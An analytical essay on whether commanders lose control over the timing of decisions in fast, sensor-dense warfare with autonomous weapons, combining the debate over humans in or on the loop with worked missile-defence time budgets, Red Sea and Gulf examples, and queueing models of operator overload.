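# Human control over the timing of decisions in fast warfare with autonomous systems and dense sensor networks

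## The claim and the ideas behind it

Commanders and weapon crews control the timing of decisions in war when they can determine when a decision is due, how many decisions arrive at once and what happens if nobody answers. For about a decade, some American and Chinese military writers have argued that people are losing this control. They point to the spread of sensors, to weapons that find and attack targets without a human pilot or gunner, and to the faster combat they expect to follow. If they are right, an officer may keep the formal authority to approve or stop an attack but have no time to use it.

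Most of the debate concerns the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, a drone spots a rocket launcher, an analyst identifies it, a commander approves a strike, a battery fires, and the drone checks the result. Tempo is how quickly a force decides and acts relative to its opponent. An artillery battery that fires and drives off before the enemy can fire back has the higher tempo.

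A person in the kill chain can be in the loop, where the system does not fire until they approve, or on the loop, where it fires unless they stop it. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* counts Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, as a case of people in the loop because its software searches drone footage for targets and passes what it finds to human decision-makers. The paper's example of people on the loop is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in autonomous mode selects targets by radar, assesses the threat and fires.

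### The argument of Hill and Gerras

"Lucy in the Chocolate Factory" (Hill and Gerras 2024) states the claim most clearly. It is the second of three essays on artificial intelligence in national defence in *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras are both professors at the college; Hill teaches strategic management and Gerras is a behavioural scientist. The journal's archive dates the essay 12 September 2024. Copies of the page show other dates at the top, including 21 December 2024 and 9 September 2026, but these are not publication dates. A *War Room* notice of 10 December 2024, for a podcast about the series (Gerras, Hill and Spahr 2024), already dates all three essays to September.

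The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel are wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt when it speeds up, and they start eating the chocolates or stuffing them into their clothes. The supervisor returns, sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up further. Hill and Gerras use the scene as a model for officers who must approve a stream of machine recommendations. Lucy's task is externally paced, meaning that a machine or an opponent sets the timing, as it does for a ship's crew with a missile on its way. In a self-paced task, the person doing the work sets the timing, as when a staff planning a raid on a fuel depot is free to choose the night.

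Hill and Gerras argue against a doctrine they call "humans with AI", after a remark by Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School that people who use AI will replace people who don't. They break the doctrine into four propositions: humans have valuable decision-making abilities that machines lack; machines have valuable abilities that humans lack; the two together have a larger set of abilities than either alone; and therefore the two together will perform better than either alone. They dispute the last proposition, because a team can have more abilities and still do worse if the way the work arrives prevents its human members from using theirs.

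The argument about timing does not depend on whether people judge better than machines. Hill and Gerras also doubt that they do, and Gerras and colleagues defend that doubt in the podcast, whose thesis is that "biology has no inherent advantages". But someone who rates human judgement highly can still accept that a tired officer with a long queue will not exercise much of it.

The argument has three steps, the first of which is that demand for fast, complex decisions is rising. Hill and Gerras attribute this to three trends they consider well under way: sensors are multiplying and producing more data, armed forces are fielding autonomous systems in large numbers, and the networks that connect operations are growing more complex. They write that together these trends will make the kill chain faster and more complicated, and that "human decision-makers will also have less control over the clock".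 A small human delay can then put machines out of sync with one another. The delays compound because each later decision is based on older information than the one before.

Bottlenecks form in the second step. People cannot slow the flow, and they become overloaded and tired. They decide badly, late or not at all, and Hill and Gerras think a late decision may be worse than a bad one. To show the volume, they quote an Israeli intelligence officer who described an endless supply of targets from Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza.

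The third step is improvisation. Overloaded people can ask for help, but in the worst moments everyone else is overloaded too. They can give up, which military culture discourages. They can also find workarounds, such as approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the machine, or changing its settings without permission. When they approve in bundles, they lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An air-defence officer has it when she sees a radar track, recognises a friendly jet coming home and expects it to descend. Undue deference is a form of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output, or its silence, with less checking than its reliability warrants. An officer shows this bias when she approves a "hostile" label without looking at the track behind it.

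Hill and Gerras conclude that keeping people in every decision will fail. Requiring human approval throughout an engagement would delay reactions and leave recommendations out of date, and workarounds for these problems would remove much of the control that the approval was meant to secure. They write that "humans with AI" will almost certainly not work in high-intensity warfare, although it probably will in some other settings. They think military AI that can make lethal decisions without human intervention is probably inevitable, and say that they take no pleasure in the argument. They leave open whether human control is worth the added risk to the mission, though they clearly lean towards thinking it is not.

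The essay is a chain of reasoning about future wars, with little evidence. Hill and Gerras quote two users of Lavender and borrow the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small errors tend to spread in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. They also cite a finding by Shane Schweitzer and others that decision-makers saw job applicants as less human when an algorithm had selected them. That finding is more relevant to compassion than to time. They give no measurements of how fast decisions arrive or how long people need to make them.

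The argument also moves too quickly from the three drivers to the conclusion that people lose control over timing. More sensors produce more detections for people to judge, but a sensor that detects an attacker from farther away gives its crew more time. Massed autonomous vehicles make delay more harmful, because many machines may stand idle or drift out of position while one person thinks. Networks spread the effects of a late decision to every unit that depends on it. Each driver puts pressure on people, but the pressure differs from case to case.

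Hill and Gerras's essay is strongest against a rule that a person must approve each shot, which the United States has not formally adopted. It is weaker against arrangements in which people set limits beforehand or supervise a system that fires by itself. Hill and Gerras describe a human in the loop for lethal decisions as current Pentagon policy, and quote Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, who said in November 2023 that there is "always a human responsible for the use of force". But someone can be responsible for the use of force without approving each shot. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that senior officers strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop but that this is not official US policy.

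### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

The idea is older than the essay. In July 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, described it and named it "hyperwar" in "On Hyperwar", an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Allen sat on SparkCognition's board, so both men had a stake in what they were predicting.

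Writers had used the word "hyperwar" in the Second World War for a conflict with many theatres at once. Husain and Allen redefined it as a conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop, which stands for observe, orient, decide and act. The American colonel John Boyd developed the loop to describe decision-making. A fighter pilot goes through it when he sees an aircraft, works out that it is hostile and turning towards him, chooses to climb, and climbs. Husain and Allen argue that removing people from the loop makes the response almost instantaneous.

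They expect two main advantages from this. People can make only so many decisions before they need rest, but software is easy to copy, so a force could make an almost unlimited number of decisions. Machines could also coordinate many sensors and weapons at once, mass them against a point that the enemy cannot reinforce in time, and scatter them again. By repeating this, a smaller force could beat a larger one. People would give broad instructions and leave thousands of individual choices to the machines.

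Husain was much more guarded than the definition in an interview that August, in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He said hyperwar would shrink the loop "to nothingness" and make it almost impossible to keep humans in it "in most places". But he left people the choice to start a war, and thought that pulling the trigger might still require a human for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He described a balance between the risk that too much human control would expose a force to a faster enemy and the risk that too little, too soon, would compromise transparency and safety.

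A Chinese officer made a similar forecast more than a year before "On Hyperwar". On 18 March 2016, Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college in Nanjing published an article on how AI would change the rules of war. Scharre quotes its central passage in *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Chen predicts that the pace of combat will rise until it reaches a "singularity", where the human brain can no longer handle the changing situation and people "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". English-language writers now call this the battlefield singularity.

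Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, surveyed Chinese-language military writing on AI and found more mixed views than the phrase "battlefield singularity" suggests. Some writers who expect a singularity think commanders will keep their authority. In the version she describes, people move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they have the final say but take no part in individual combat decisions. She thought it unlikely that the Chinese military had reached a consensus. Its leaders prefer to centralize decisions, which might attract them to machines as a way to bypass subordinates they distrust, or might make them just as reluctant to delegate to a machine.

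Chinese and American writers reached similar forecasts, but their agreement is weak evidence for either forecast because, as Kania found, Chinese strategists had followed American plans for military AI closely. She also traced much of their thinking to the Go match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, in the same month as Chen's article. Some Chinese strategists took the match as proof that a machine could do the kind of reasoning that war requires. But the match was little evidence of who would control the timing of decisions in a battle, because Go players see the whole board and agree on the time limits beforehand.

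The forecasts also differ in how much control people would lose. Hill and Gerras are mainly concerned with approvals inside the kill chain. Allen and Husain would hand most of the fighting to machines and leave the commander to set the intent. Scharre's worst case goes further, with people choosing to start a war and then being unable to control its escalation or end it when they wish. He judged that outcome unlikely in the near or middle term, and in the 2025 interview he still thought it might take several decades for war to become too fast for humans to control. He pointed out that a small area of combat already runs at machine speed, because navies and armies have had automated defences against missiles and rockets since at least the 1980s, and he expects that area to grow.

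All these writers treat speed as an advantage that forces will pursue, and Scharre adds that rivalry may push armed forces to keep up with a faster opponent. One critic, who took part in four American war games about unmanned systems, recalled in Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* that the games assumed speed was valuable when they should have tested whether it was.

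### Three ways of losing the clock

People can lose control over the timing of decisions in three ways, which Hill and Gerras treat as one. A crew can experience any one of them without the others.

Someone else may set the deadline for a decision. When a missile flies towards a ship, its speed and the range at which the radar detects it limit the crew's time budget, which is the seconds or minutes between detecting something and the last moment when acting still works. That time is short even if the crew has had nothing else to do all day.

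Someone else may control how quickly decisions reach a person. Suppose an analyst needs two minutes to check a proposed target, and software proposes forty an hour. Even if no target is urgent, each hour brings eighty minutes of work, so the backlog grows until the analyst does less checking, a colleague helps, or targets arrive more slowly. In the chocolate factory scene from *I Love Lucy*, Lucy had both this problem and a deadline, because the conveyor belt controlled both how many chocolates came and how long each stayed within reach.

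The machine may also act when nobody answers. If two officers, one in the loop and one on it, each have ten seconds to decide and both hesitate, only the second officer's weapon fires. The first officer's ship may be hit because of the delay. If the second officer's system has misidentified an airliner, the passengers are killed.

People choose that default before the fight, sometimes through prior authorisation, which is permission to fire given in advance within stated limits of target, place and time. Scharre's example is the automatic mode on US Navy warships, which can detect and shoot down incoming threats by itself once people activate it. A crew that switches it on has made its decision early. Whether the crew has also given up control depends on how well its chosen limits fit what happens next, and on whether anyone can still switch the system off in time.

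The "someone else" can also be on one's own side. A defender cannot make an incoming missile slow down, but a commander can lower a daily quota of targets, and an engineer can lengthen a timer. A short piece of fiction in Military Strategy Magazine shows how hard it may be for the officer making the decision to tell these two kinds of time pressure apart. An AI system called ARGUS warns an officer that her decision window is closing and puts a 60-second countdown beside the request for authorisation. She suspects that the enemy is baiting NATO into firing first, but after a week of successful engagements she is inclined to accept the system's advice. Such a countdown could reflect a weapon's flight time or a number someone entered into the software months earlier.

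## How an incoming weapon sets the deadline

A few distances and speeds are enough to estimate how much time a crew has against an incoming weapon. Machines use part of that time, and people have the rest. The radar needs several looks to confirm that it is following a real object, and the interceptor, the missile that the defender fires, needs time to fly out.

### A ship's time budget

Take a cruise missile flying just above the sea. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides the missile from a ship's radar until it is close. It comes into view at a distance of about

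d ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

where d is in kilometres, h1 is the height of the radar antenna in metres and h2 is the height of the missile in metres. The 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, which engineers multiply by 4/3 here because the air bends radar beams slightly downwards. In an example from RF Essentials, a reference site on radio engineering, an antenna 30 m up first sees a missile 5 m above the sea at 31.8 km. An antenna 20 m up sees it at 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers the difference in 14 seconds.

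The rest of the budget needs more assumptions, which are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship. The radar antenna is 20 m above the water and the missile flies at 5 m, so the radar detects it at 27.6 km. The crew wants to intercept the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The interceptor averages 900 m/s, and the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm the track, which is its running estimate of the missile's position and course.

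A missile at 300 m/s takes about 75 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 5 km point. Confirming the track takes 10 seconds and the interceptor needs nearly 6 to reach the same point, which leaves about 60 seconds for people. A missile at 900 m/s covers the same stretch in about 25 seconds and leaves them about 10. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the crew's time to about a sixth because confirming the track and flying the interceptor out still take just as long.

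In general, the people's share is

(D − R)/v − c − R/u

where D is the detection distance, R is the closest acceptable interception, v is the missile's speed, c is the time to confirm the track and u is the interceptor's speed.

A careful crew also wants time for a second shot in case the first misses. If it needs 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor has hit, the first interception must happen farther out, so the crew must fire earlier. Against the slower missile, this shortens the time to decide by about 14 seconds, to about 45. Against the faster one, the crew can't wait for the first result before firing again, because it would have to fire the first interceptor before the missile had come over the horizon. It can still fire two interceptors together, but then it uses two even if one would have been enough.

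The table shows the same calculation for the ship's own radar and for an airborne sensor that detects the missile at 150 km. Times are in seconds, rounded to the nearest five.

| | Ship's radar, missile at 300 m/s | Ship's radar, missile at 900 m/s | Airborne sensor, missile at 300 m/s | Airborne sensor, missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight to the 5 km point | 75 | 25 | 485 | 160 |
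| Confirming the track | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interceptor's flight | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for people, one shot | 60 | 10 | 470 | 145 |
| Left for people, with time for a second shot | 45 | none | 455 | 125 |

The result for the ship's radar is roughly consistent with a US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, which gives less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it. But the time left for the crew depends heavily on assumptions such as the interceptor's speed. The Sea Sparrow, long a standard NATO missile for ship self-defence, averages 350 m/s according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). At that speed the interceptor needs 14 seconds to reach the 5 km point, which leaves the crew facing the faster missile less than one second. The Sea Sparrow's fire control is automatic, and its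 operators are there only to intervene.

### Seconds in the Red Sea

American crews worked to deadlines like these when the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked shipping in the Red Sea from late 2023. Some of its weapons were anti-ship ballistic missiles. These come down from high altitude, so the horizon hides them less than it hides cruise missiles, but they are much faster. In a CBS *60 Minutes* report (transcribed by Rev as *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*), Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, said they travel at about Mach 5 and that a destroyer's captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said his crew could see such a missile when it was one to two minutes away.

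Cooper told CBS, in an interview quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, that the missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact. By that estimate, the captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide, or 12 to 20 per cent of the missile's flight time.

In *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), the ship's commander, Jeremy Robertson, says that responding to a missile took 9 to 20 seconds from start to finish. In that time, the crew had to work out whether the missile was coming towards the ship and whether the ship's weapons could reach it, then make sure that nobody was out on deck.

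Even a slow missile can use up nearly all the time available to stop it. On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of such missiles as around 1,100 km/h, close to that of the slower missile in the example. At that speed, the missile was about six seconds from hitting the Gravely. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more (The War Zone, *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*), with more than 40 seconds left. A defence official would not tell Navy Times why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped this one. The crew may have detected it late, hesitated,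 or fired and missed.

### How sensors can add time

A sensor on an aircraft or balloon can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon. If it detects the missile at 150 km and everything else stays the same, the crew has about 470 seconds against the slower missile, instead of about a minute, and about 145 seconds against the faster one, instead of 10.

The sensor does not need to fly very high. By the horizon formula, a radar about 1,170 m up can see a missile 5 m above the sea at 150 km. Zinger and Krill's *Mountain Top* describes a US Navy demonstration in Hawaii in early 1996 that used almost exactly this height. Radars light enough for an aircraft did not yet exist, so engineers put the equipment on a mountain site 3,800 feet (1,158 m) above the sea. A warship offshore used data from the site to intercept low-flying drones beyond the ship's own horizon. Zinger and Krill point out that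 intercepting targets farther away leaves time for further attempts.

The higher a sensor is, the farther away it can detect a target. *Extending the Horizon*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares detection ranges for a target 300 feet up. A sensor 10 feet off the ground detects it at about 25 nautical miles (46 km), one on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet detects it at 144 nautical miles (267 km), and one on an aircraft at 60,000 feet detects it at about 323 nautical miles (598 km).

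A denser sensor network can give a defender more time, contrary to Hill and Gerras's view of sensors. The right sensor in the right place can give a crew under attack enough time for a short discussion instead of a reflexive response.

Sensors can also give crews time to prepare long before a launch. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, told *60 Minutes* that his ships would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and then come under attack five or ten minutes later. Once the crews knew this pattern, seeing a drone on radar gave them many times more warning than the captain's 9 to 15 seconds. Crews can do some work even earlier, so that it does not have to fit into the last minute. Defense One (2025) reports that in the six to nine hours before the destroyer USS Stockdale sailed into danger, its crew sent data ashore for analysis and adjusted the ship's radar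 and tactics at least three times.

Early warning does not always give a crew more time to shoot, however. Dahlgren (2023), in *Getting on Track*, distinguishes knowing that someone has launched missiles in a general direction from knowing where each one will be at a given moment. The first is enough for a crew to sound an alarm or clear the deck, but aiming an interceptor requires the second. In the time-budget formula, D is therefore the distance at which the track becomes good enough to fire on, and a satellite that sees the launch may not change it. Dahlgren argues for sensors on satellites and aircraft that can supply tracks of that quality. Several large defence contractors, including Lockheed Martin and L3Harris, helped pay for his report, but this does not affect the geometry behind his argument.

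### What cancels the gain

A sensor with a longer range also detects more objects. A circle with a radius of 150 km covers about 29 times the area of one with a radius of 27.6 km, so if low-flying aircraft and drones are spread evenly, the crew has about 29 times as many of them to sort through. Most will be harmless, but a person or a machine has to establish that.

Some tracks will be ambiguous. A fast missile can look like several objects if the network combines its sensors' reports badly, according to SpaceNews's account of Dahlgren's report. Near a coast, objects are often hard to identify. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, warns that an attacker can hide among ordinary air traffic, and that echoes from land and unusual atmospheric conditions make detection harder. In his fictional opening example, an attacking aircraft leaves a stream of airliners.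 The ships track it as "unknown, assumed friendly" and label it hostile for certain only when it releases its missiles. The radar detects the aircraft early, but strict rules of engagement prevent the crews from using most of the warning time.

Resolving doubt about a track can take more time than detecting it farther away gains. In the example of the fast missile and the ship's radar, taking 20 seconds instead of 10 to confirm the track leaves no time to decide. Firing before the doubt is resolved risks hitting friendly forces. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters, though all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. Early accounts do not state how long the shooter had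 to decide, so the case shows that identification can fail in a crowded sky, but not that haste caused the failure.

Attackers can also fire many weapons at once. If four missiles arrive together, a crew has the same 60 seconds to deal with all of them, or about 15 seconds each if it takes them in turn. The Gulf states faced much larger attacks in 2026. By 3 March, four days into the war, the United Arab Emirates had detected 186 Iranian ballistic missiles and 812 drones, according to defence ministry figures collected by Reuters (2026). That averages about one weapon every six minutes, but weapons fired in salvos arrive much closer together. By the end of the month, Iran had fired almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones at Gulf countries, which had used at least 2,400 interceptors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend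 Gulf* (2026).

The early figures also suggest that time is not the only constraint. Qatar intercepted 98 of 101 ballistic missiles but only 24 of 39 drones, although drones are far slower. A drone flying at 50 m/s, roughly the speed of a Shahed, would leave the crew in the example more than seven minutes even if it appeared at 27.6 km. Drones may get through because radars find them late, because there are too many of them, or because a defender saves its interceptors for more dangerous weapons. The ministry's totals don't show how much each cause contributed. Middle East Eye reports that Russia sends Shaheds into Ukraine in numbers meant to overwhelm the air defences and run down their stocks.

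An attacker can also shorten the time available for each weapon. Dahlgren warns that new hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, may stay below the view of ground radars until it is too late to react. Manoeuvring also makes it harder to predict where an interceptor should meet the missile. A stealthy missile reflects less radar energy, so a sensor may not detect it until long after it comes over the horizon. If the airborne sensor in the example detected the fast missile at 75 km instead of 150 km, the crew's share of the time would fall from 145 seconds to about 62.

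The extra sensors are vulnerable. CSIS notes that distributed sensors need strong networks to deliver their data, and that commanders compete for aircraft that can do several jobs. It also describes an American radar balloon that broke loose in 2015 and drifted for hundreds of miles before crashing in Pennsylvania. If the balloon is lost or an enemy jams the link, a crew that has come to rely on eight minutes of warning is back to one minute.

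### From milliseconds to minutes

The time available varies widely between types of defence. Active protection systems such as Israel's Trophy shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a vehicle. They work in milliseconds, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the American AI policy group ARI. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a flash of light. Guns that protect bases from rockets and mortar shells have a few seconds after the radar detects a round.

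Defences against longer-range ballistic missiles have minutes to respond. The flight time is roughly √(2x/g), where x is the missile's range and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This estimate ignores air resistance and the time the rocket motor burns, and assumes that the missile takes the path that needs the least energy. It gives about four minutes for 300 km and seven and a half for 1,000 km. The defender has less time than this to decide, because detection, tracking and interception take up part of the flight. Distances across the Gulf are so short that Georgetown Security Studies Review calls response times there too tight and argues for a shared warning network.

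| Defence | Time available | What people can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle active protection | Milliseconds | Switch the system on and set its limits beforehand |
| Guns against rockets and mortar shells | Seconds | Set limits beforehand, and perhaps stop the gun |
| Ship against a cruise missile, using its own radar | Usually under a minute | Approve or stop an engagement if the missile is slow enough |
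| Ship against an anti-ship ballistic missile | One to two minutes, with 9 to 15 seconds for the captain | Make one rehearsed decision |
| Regional defence against ballistic missiles | Several minutes at most | Check tracks, share out interceptors and warn civilians |

The same equipment can appear in more than one row. A Patriot battery, which can fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval, may face a ballistic missile one minute and an aircraft of uncertain identity the next. Nuclear forces also get only minutes of warning, but their leaders must decide whether to retaliate, which is far harder than deciding whether to intercept.

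When there is the least time to respond, people still make a decision, but they make it before the attack. Whitely describes how a ship's operators enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic firing in advance. The system then detects, tracks and assigns weapons while the operators watch. In his fictional battle, the officers enter these conditions earlier in the evening, and one ship outside the data network survives because its system launches a missile by itself, as its officers had authorised it to do.

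Even writers who want people to approve each action allow exceptions for cases like this. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer designs that require a person's consent, except when the time available is close to zero. The ARI article proposes a minimum wait of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack, but exempts systems that fire at incoming munitions.

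### Deadlines that physics does not set

A missile on its way to a ship sets a hard deadline, since a crew that responds too late may be killed. A target that can move sets a softer deadline, because an attacker who waits too long loses the target but can usually search for it again. A rocket launcher driving away at 10 m/s is 600 m from its last known position after one minute and 3 km away after five.

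The Houthis also faced such a deadline. Miguez concluded that they used surveillance drones to refine their aim. He observed five to ten minutes between drone and attack, and a warship at 30 knots travels 4.6 to 9.3 km in that time. If they fired too late, they wasted a missile or had to send another drone. Better sensors help here too, because an attacker who can keep watching a target has less reason to rush.

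Commanders can also impose deadlines to act faster than the enemy or to carry out more strikes in a day. The officer at the console may not be able to tell such a deadline from a physical one, as with the fictional ARGUS countdown.

The ARI article opens with an imagined case in which an officer on a destroyer sees a fast attack boat closing on an aircraft carrier's escort group, and a machine recommends an attack with 94 per cent confidence. She has time to read the score but not to ask what accounts for the other six per cent. The article does not give the boat's distance, but at 50 knots a boat needs about six and a half minutes to cover 10 km. The officer is right to hurry if the boat is about to launch a missile. If it has to come much closer first, she has time to ask her question, and she is rushed only because of how her own side set up the decision.

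## When decisions arrive faster than people can make them

The officer watching the fast attack boat had one decision to make. If several boats approach while software proposes targets elsewhere, each decision also has to wait until she has finished the earlier ones. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts the length of that wait by modeling the person who approves strikes much like a clerk serving customers.

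### An officer as a queue

The model needs two rates. Decisions arrive at an average rate λ, and the officer can complete them at an average rate μ if there is always one waiting. Utilisation, the share of her time that incoming tasks take up, is λ/μ. In the simplest version, which mathematicians call M/M/1, one person handles decisions in the order they arrive. The gaps between arrivals and the handling times both vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from a decision's arrival to its answer is

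1/(μ − λ)

and the share of decisions that take longer than a deadline T is

e^(−(μ−λ)T).

Suppose the officer needs an average of 20 seconds per decision, so μ is 3 per minute, and each decision has a deadline of 60 seconds.

| Arrivals per minute | Utilisation | Mean time from arrival to answer | Answered late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30 seconds | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 60 seconds | 37% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 200 seconds | 74% |
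| 3 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

When two decisions arrive each minute, the officer is free a third of the time but still answers more than a third of them late. Raising the arrival rate by 35 per cent, to 2.7 a minute, more than triples the mean time to an answer. A commander who looks only at how busy officers are on average will overestimate how much more they can take on.

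If three or more decisions arrive each minute, the officer never catches up. At four a minute, the backlog grows by about one decision a minute. After ten minutes, a new decision has about ten ahead of it and waits more than three minutes before she looks at it.

### Bursts, tired officers and decisions that expire

All the waiting in this example comes from irregularity. If a decision arrived every 30 seconds and took exactly 20, none would wait. Combat is often more irregular than in the M/M/1 model, because attackers fire salvos and a single radar sweep can reveal many objects at once. Suppose twelve decisions arrive together every six minutes, an average of two a minute, and each takes exactly 20 seconds. The officer answers three within the 60-second deadline and nine after it, then sits idle for two minutes until the next burst. She answers 75 per cent of decisions late instead of 37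 per cent, although her average workload is the same.

The model also assumes that decisions can wait indefinitely. In combat, many expire because the missile has hit or the launcher has driven away. An officer who discards expired decisions keeps her backlog from growing forever, but if four arrive each minute and she can handle three, she never gets to at least a quarter of them. If she is on the loop, the weapon fires in those cases without anyone checking the target.

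Handling time also changes, because people can hurry when they see a long queue and they slow down when they are tired or bored. Engineers who model this usually cite the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then gets worse. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson based the law on experiments with mice in 1908, so it is weak evidence for a model of officers. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, report that human operators in their earlier experiment worked fastest at a moderate load and more slowly when they had been very idle or very busy. If so, the M/M/1 figures are too optimistic near the limit, because an officer who has been busy for a long time completes fewer than three decisions a minute.

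### Skipping some decisions to make others properly

Hurrying shortens the queue, but it only helps if a quick answer is nearly as good as a slow one. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) assume that accuracy follows an S-curve as the operator spends more time on a task, staying low for the first few seconds, climbing steeply and then levelling off. Accuracy follows such a curve if the operator gathers unreliable evidence bit by bit and reports a threat only once the total passes a threshold, because the total is almost always too small after a second or two.

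In one of their examples, an operator has 30 seconds for ten identical tasks. The chance of getting a task right after t seconds is 1/(1 + e^(5−t)). If the operator divides the time equally, each task gets 3 seconds and has a 12 per cent chance of success, so the operator gets about 1.2 right. The best policy is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four. Each of those then has a 92 per cent chance of success, and the operator gets about 3.7 right.

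Srivastava and colleagues also consider tasks that lose value while they wait. As the penalty for waiting rises, the best time to spend on each task shrinks to a minimum, then drops straight to zero, at which point it is better to skip the task. For the curve in the example, that minimum is just under seven seconds. An officer who fits this curve and responds to pressure by giving every task three seconds is therefore making almost the worst choice available.

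The result depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong answer. The model gives a point for each correct answer and deducts nothing for a mistake. It also starts from an accuracy near zero, which suits spotting a small object in a video. But an officer who guesses between "friendly" and "hostile" is right about half the time if both are equally common. Suppose that accuracy starts near 50 per cent and rises to 100 along the same curve. Rushing through all ten tasks then produces about 5.6 right answers and 4.4 wrong ones, while doing four properly produces about 3.8 right answers and almost no wrong ones. Rushing is better if mistakes carry no penalty, but if each mistake loses a point, doing four properly wins by 3.7 points to 1.2.

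Skipping tasks also has drawbacks, which differ between attack and defence. An officer who drops six proposed strikes lets six targets survive for the moment, but if she drops six unidentified tracks, one of them may be a missile. In the model, all ten tasks are identical, so it does not matter which four the operator keeps. A real officer has to work out which tracks are most urgent, and that takes some of the same 30 seconds.

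Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, reach the opposite advice by assuming that each further second spent on a task adds less value than the one before. Under that assumption, the best policy is to process every task. The operator works without a break until reaching a set maximum workload, and after that rests before each task. Whether an overloaded officer should skip tasks or skim them therefore depends on how her accuracy rises with time on the particular job. A navy could measure this in a simulator before deciding what its officers should do.

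### Software that controls the queue

Savla and Frazzoli do not let tasks go straight to the operator. They put a gate in between, which opens or stays shut depending on how busy the operator has recently been. Engineers call this task-release control. The software tracks recent load as a number x between 0 and 1, which changes according to

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

where b is 1 while the operator is working and 0 while the operator is resting, and τ sets how quickly the effects of work build up and wear off. If τ is five minutes, someone who starts fully rested and works without a break reaches 0.63 after five minutes. The gate releases the next task only when x is at or below a threshold. It drops no tasks; it only delays them.

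Savla and Frazzoli prove that no other way of timing the releases could keep the queue under control at a higher arrival rate. The rule makes the operator rest even when work is waiting, which can increase the number of decisions she completes. Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds per decision when she works continuously but only 20 seconds when she works 80 per cent of the time. She completes two decisions a minute without breaks and 2.4 with a five-second pause after each decision, so if decisions arrive at 2.2 a minute, she can keep up only if she pauses.

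The proof assumes that identical tasks arrive at regular intervals. It shows that the backlog will not grow forever, but not that each decision will meet its deadline. A five-second delay is harmless when a target will stay in place for an hour, but unacceptable when a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to respond to a ballistic missile.

In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, Gupta and Srivastava (2022) model software that can advise an operator to rest, skip a task, handle it normally or handle it with extra care. Careful work earns a larger reward but takes longer and tires the operator more, which slows down later tasks. The best choice depends on the length of the queue and the operator's mental state, so extra care is not always best. They assume the software can track this state as the operator works, for example from brain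 waves or pupil size, which would be hard to achieve in an operations room. They add that a designer should ideally control the rate at which tasks arrive so that skipping is never the best option.

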